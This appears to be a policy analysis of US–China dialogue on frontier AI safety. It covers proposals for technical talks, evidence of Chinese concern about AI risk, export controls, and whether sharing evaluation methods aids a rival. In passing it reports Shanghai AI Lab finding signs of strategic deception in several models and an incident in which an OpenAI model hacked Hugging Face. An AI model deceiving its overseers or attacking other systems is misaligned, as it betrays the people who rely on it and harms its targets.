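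He also thinks Americans could learn from Chinese regulators, who require models to be registered and tested but haven't dramatically slowed innovation. He wouldn't copy their system, because parts of it conflict with free speech and with American limits on state power over companies.

Contact should also show each country what precautions the other is taking. Leaders who know nothing about them will assume the other side has none and is racing recklessly ahead. Sheehan doesn't expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes some risk "very seriously". But he argues that a long conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Such work doesn't guarantee that China will act, but knowing about it helps Washington predict what China might do.

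Sheehan also gives a reason, which Singer mostly leaves unsaid, for refusing to trade chips for safety. AI safety needs sustained effort, he argues, so a government that treats it as a grudging concession to a rival won't do it well. If Chinese officials want only a trade, he says, the United States should walk away.

Singer and his colleague Sheehan differ mainly in how they would decide what to share. Knight and Singer sort information by type, sharing methods and withholding tactics and findings. Sheehan would judge a technique by its effects, which might allow sharing some techniques that Knight and Singer's rule would exclude.

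### A wider agreement

A year before Singer made his case, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner wanted Trump to negotiate an "AI deal" with China. They begin *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) by claiming that the United States can't keep powerful AI to itself. China, they argue, has enough skilled engineers, and export controls only delay its access to computing power. They add that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so an American lead in chips won't produce an equally large lead in performance.

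If China is going to have powerful AI anyway, how its leaders see American intentions affects safety. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule. A government that saw American AI as a threat to its survival might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or concentrate its resources on a huge data centre. They think Trump's transactional approach could help, because the two countries could make a deal on shared dangers without having the same values.

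The two countries would need a way to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner take inspiration from the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War exercise in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways to check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. They also suggest that Washington show good faith by paying to fix security flaws in open-source software that everyone uses.

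They propose much more than the technical talks Singer favors, including political reassurance for the Chinese leadership and commitments that each side can check. But they expect vigorous competition to continue, so their proposal isn't quite the broad détente that Singer rejects.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development itself. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, came out shortly before the September talks in New York. They argue that people working on controlling AI lack time more than they lack chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could give them more time.

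Conner and his colleagues say this doesn't require trust, because the Communist Party cares above all about staying in power and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably worries less about Chinese companies than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Conner and his colleagues wanted the American delegation to ask the Chinese whether they would.

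They would have opened the talks with a technical briefing on an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and let the Chinese side ask questions. Then they hoped for five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to justify slowing down. It would start narrow and could widen later.
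3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting. Officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups could all take part.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on keeping models under control.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control.

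The two governments agreed later that month to create an incident channel, which roughly matches the first item. The fourth item is the most unusual. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain from publishing this research even if China published none of its own, because Chinese developers could build it into the open-weight models that people download worldwide.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *Tech insiders are building bunkers* went further, calling on Trump and Xi to secure a strong international agreement to end "reckless competition".

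Singer's proposed talks would not cover the pace of AI development, which Conner and his colleagues would make the main item on the agenda. They also disagree about openness. Knight and Singer would withhold anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, as research on alignment and control often does.

### Chinese positions

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. The next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified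 suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reported that his colleague Mao Ning had made the same complaint five days earlier and called China's position "consistent".

In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained that chips keep coming up in discussions of safety because each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. An obvious question for Beijing, then, is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to computing power.

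Chinese state media have also asked for reciprocity. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for them. According to the Center for American Progress, the post asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, and said Washington should prove that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. The post suggested starting with investigations and outside audits of companies such as Anthropic.

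The most developed Chinese proposal comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian is deputy director. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, takes her categories from the International AI Safety Report, to which Singer contributed:

- **Misuse by non-state actors** comes first, because she sees it as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments could identify kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also work together against terrorism and fraud.
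- **Malfunctions** would be the business of a joint technical group that met regularly to compare methods of evaluation, testing before release and incident reporting.
- **Systemic risks**, such as harm to children and the loss of jobs, may be the least politically sensitive topic and so an easy place to show goodwill.

Xiao also wants each government to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later become a fuller crisis channel. She thinks both countries need better links between their governments, which have the authority to handle a crisis, and the companies and universities that have much of the knowledge about frontier AI. She acknowledges that Beijing contributed to the problem by not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to supply most of the ideas.

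Other Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also favour starting with non-state actors. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the American Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, so that criminals can't pick whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse the models. Qi Haotian largely agrees, provided that the measures target specific high-risk uses and don't impose broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which poorer countries need for development. Zheng Lefeng thinks two countries can't contain such a widely available technology alone and would extend their understandings through the United Nations.

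Xiao's agenda overlaps heavily with Singer's, including the work on testing, but unlike him, she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks.

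## Where the positions part, and the evidence

### How worried Beijing is

Singer's proposal could work even if China's leaders fear falling behind more than they fear AI. They only have to be worried enough about AI to send knowledgeable people to a meeting and let them discuss testing without asking for chips in return. McGuire's case depends on the wish to catch up far outweighing that worry. A government can have both motives at once, so evidence that China is racing weakens Singer's case less than it might seem to.

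Singer co-wrote the most detailed study of CnAISDA, and it is more sceptical than his later articles. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. The researchers found that the network mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself. It also didn't appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English, and the network's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

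Singer and his co-authors thought that the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in global discussions. They had a higher opinion of the people involved, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". But they wrote that this group held a minority position in Chinese AI policy. The best sign of interest higher up was a Politburo study session in April 2025, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring and emergency response.

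These findings make CnAISDA a reasonable place to look for dialogue experts, as Singer proposed in 2026. Its members know their foreign counterparts and have access to officials, and some of its member institutions test models even though the network itself doesn't. But Americans could mistake the members' views for Beijing's. An official who hears real alarm from Yao still doesn't know what concessions the Politburo would make. Another, more practical obstacle is that the US government has put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List of organisations under special export restrictions.

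Singer's main evidence that China has changed since 2024 is testing by Shanghai AI Lab, another CnAISDA member. In July 2025 the lab evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. Singer concluded that recognition of extreme risks "is no longer one-sided".

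The lab is state-backed, so its work is some evidence of official interest. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab's technical report, credits Concordia AI in its acknowledgements with the biological and chemical evaluation, the part closest to Singer's concerns. Concordia is an independent social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, and it would presumably care about these risks whatever the government thought.

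Other Chinese groups have continued this kind of work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of frontier-risk tests from an institute whose director, Zeng Yi, helped to build CnAISDA. In November, Concordia and the developer Z.ai produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai's involvement is notable because it had released the weights of GLM-5.3 only three months earlier. It would be much better evidence if Z.ai held back a later model because of the framework. Singer cites no case in which a Chinese developer has delayed a release over an extreme-risk test.

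Official language has also become more alarming. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

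The Chinese reaction to Dario Amodei's essay on pacing is harder to interpret than the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Amodei combined his proposal with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). Chinese state media mostly attacked those calls and his comments about China, and barely discussed pacing. Outside the government, sceptics questioned Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown could work. But some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in pacing as one response to growing risks.

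Private conversations with unnamed people can't show how widespread that interest is, and some opposition is on the record. At a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder it (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

Overall, the evidence supports the view that China has the modest level of concern about AI risk that Singer's proposed talks require. It doesn't show that Beijing would accept a costly safety measure. A legal duty to test models for extreme risks before release would show this, particularly if regulators used it to stop a leading Chinese company from releasing a model.

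### Whether testing methods give away capability

A paper that Singer co-wrote in 2025 gives some support to RAND's worry that discussing tests could help the other side build dangerous models.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
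- It could help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then considered these risks in four areas of research.

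| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a model or a data centre | Checking a known claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, rarely makes AI more capable | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security; a partner might build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | They mostly set down what both sides already know | Countries might shape the standards to suit themselves; very detailed guidance could be sensitive |
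| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Everyone involved can use it, so a secret advantage is less likely | A partner might misuse computing power, tamper with the software or use it to build stronger models |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Tests measure a model and don't directly improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it; tests of hacking skill may reveal secrets |

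Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. So the subject Singer put first in 2026 was one he and his co-authors had rated among the harder ones a year earlier. They added that rivals needn't avoid the harder areas, and they didn't compare the benefits, which could be large enough to justify more risk. They based their ratings on argument and examples, and ran no experiment to see how much a rival would gain.

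One of Bucknall and colleagues' main worries about evaluations is that developers can improve a product with the same techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. Singer's distinction between method and content addresses this worry, because Knight and Singer would keep such techniques secret. Much of what they would share, such as how to organise a red team or secure a laboratory, arguably belongs under protocols, where Bucknall and colleagues saw little risk.

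But a good test can be useful to a rival even if nobody reveals the results. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer trying to build a dangerous ability into a model could use the test to measure its progress. Withholding tactics and findings doesn't prevent this. They suggest choosing less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, which would avoid most of the problem. But those subjects would leave out pathogens and cyberattacks, which Singer's talks are meant to address.

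American and Chinese researchers already share a lot of knowledge. They work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report cites Inspect, a testing toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute. General advice on testing would therefore add little to what Chinese laboratories can learn elsewhere. The danger comes from sharing details that government testers and companies don't publish, which may also be the most useful ones for the other side's safety work.

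The US government seems willing to take some of this risk. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two countries to share testing methods, though he didn't say how much he would be willing to disclose.

Before a meeting, a government could test whether the material it plans to share is safe to share. It could give the material to one independent team and nothing to another, then see whether the first team gets a model to provide more help with dangerous tasks. This would catch an accidental leak of testers' techniques, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese developer could use the same material over several years.

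If verification is one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, as the 2025 paper suggests, it is unclear why Singer and Knight left it out of their agenda. Joint research on verification could start before anyone had agreed to a slowdown, and Singer has since called for more investment in it. But many verification proposals involve tracking how much computing power each side uses, which would mean discussing chips again.

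### Chips, trade officials and the guest list

Singer wants technical experts to take part in the talks and chips to be left out of them. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubts that anyone can fully separate AI talks from the rest of the US–China relationship. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) goes further, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue.

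The Geneva record partly supports Singer. China's own summary, which Geopolitechs translated, names Yang Tao as the Chinese co-chair. He ran the foreign ministry department that handles North America. In the summary, China also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions in AI, as RSIS noted. Both details fit Singer's claim that China came to talk about politics and export controls.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Chinese technology ministries among the participants, so China didn't necessarily lack expertise. The talks still stalled, so sending more experts probably won't be enough unless the two governments first agree on what to discuss.

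In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) accept Singer's account of Geneva but suggest a slightly different remedy. They want each side to pair senior officials with technical experts from its own government agencies, who would meet often. Singer and Knight would rely more on people just outside government. A dialogue might well need both, because agency staff could act on what they learned and outsiders could speak more freely.

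MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks. They would also stop American officials from using the talks to press China to abandon open models, because Beijing would see that as a way to hold back its companies. The talks would still cover how to make open models more secure, which Knight and Singer largely leave out.

People who negotiate trade now handle the talks on the American side, which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from trade. Fudan University attributes Bessent's role partly to the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and notes that trade teams were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recommends leaving export controls to the economic channels that already handle them, but in 2026 the same channel also handled AI safety.

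Before November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent American chips in a third country without importing any. Under a new US rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

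The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. So Bessent's department was tightening chip controls while he prepared for talks on AI safety. Even if he leaves chips off the agenda, his Chinese counterparts will know that his department helped write the restrictions.

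China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the summit, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported. Xi's friendly remarks at the summit are a weak test of whether safety talks can survive such a dispute. A better test would be whether working-level experts kept meeting during the dispute.

There is also some reason to doubt that China would concede much in exchange for chips. In May, Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. By late that month Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy them. Fudan University blamed the American terms, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and required testing on American soil, raising Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing evidently wouldn't accept chips on just any terms,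 which strengthens Singer's case against offering them for safety promises.

Shared danger alone won't protect the talks from a political crisis. Kimmel recalls that China suspended climate talks, along with several military and law enforcement dialogues, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Climate is at least as clear a common interest as AI safety. The next delegation lists will show whether either government has moved closer to Singer's model. If the delegates are mostly trade officials, a technical exchange is unlikely.

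### What talks have produced

Singer's proposal is worth the trouble only if expert discussions change how governments or companies handle dangerous models. Sceptics think both governments may prefer to talk without changing anything at home, since they could use the talks to improve their image and put off binding rules.

For the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety to score twelve possible topics for official AI safety talks. The former officials had all taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Participants scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance of meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks.

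Both groups generally thought the topics were valuable. The former officials thought only two had a better than 50% chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI models; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

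Thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts and referrals can't give a reliable ranking. The former officials were all American, so their scores are weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. Even so, the gap between the groups is relevant to Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues. People in those meetings don't have to get a government to approve a text. The former officials have tried to get that approval, though their bad experiences could make them too pessimistic about a new subject.

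The results support Singer's choice of subjects more than his hopes of progress. Biological threats and non-state actors ranked near the top, but the former officials rated neither above 50% for feasibility. Nuclear risk, one of their two top choices, was already the subject of an agreement.

Kimmel's examples of past failures also weaken the case for relying on a hotline, which R Street prefers to a treaty. During the Chinese spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Agreements can also fail. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage, but Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable because neither trusted the other to judge its intentions.

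Singer wrote that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The main evidence against this is the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima six months later. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026) calls it their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. He was Biden's national security adviser, so he is also defending his own record.

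The Geneva meeting may have contributed to the agreement, but it wasn't the only cause. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) writes that the agreement followed "a year of grinding diplomacy", which would mean that work began months before Geneva. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Historians would need both governments' negotiating records to know how much the Geneva meeting contributed.

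The achievement at Lima is also easy to overstate. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues, including Singer, described it as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The published commitment is narrower, covering only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each country would have kept humans in control anyway. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

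The two presidents' affirmation of human control in Lima is therefore evidence against calling the whole diplomatic effort of 2023 and 2024 a failure. Singer's narrower judgement about Geneva still looks fair, since the meeting produced no agreement of its own and the planned second round never took place. The Lima affirmation also does not show that experts can usefully compare tests, because it required no exchange of technical methods.

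Better evidence for that kind of influence comes from steps taken outside the bilateral talks, none of which a treaty required. Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace CnAISDA partly to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Chinese scientists and officials saw Britain and the United States announce their AI safety institutes. In 2024, developers from several countries promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks. A Chinese industry alliance later produced its own commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

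The order of events doesn't prove that the meetings caused the changes. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s, and a company can sign a commitment without altering its products. But the study offers a plausible account of how contact abroad gave these people a model to copy and more influence at home. That account fits Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel at least as well as Singer's plan for official talks. A successful bilateral dialogue would produce similar evidence. For example, a Chinese laboratory might change its biological tests after a meeting and be able to explain what it had learned there.
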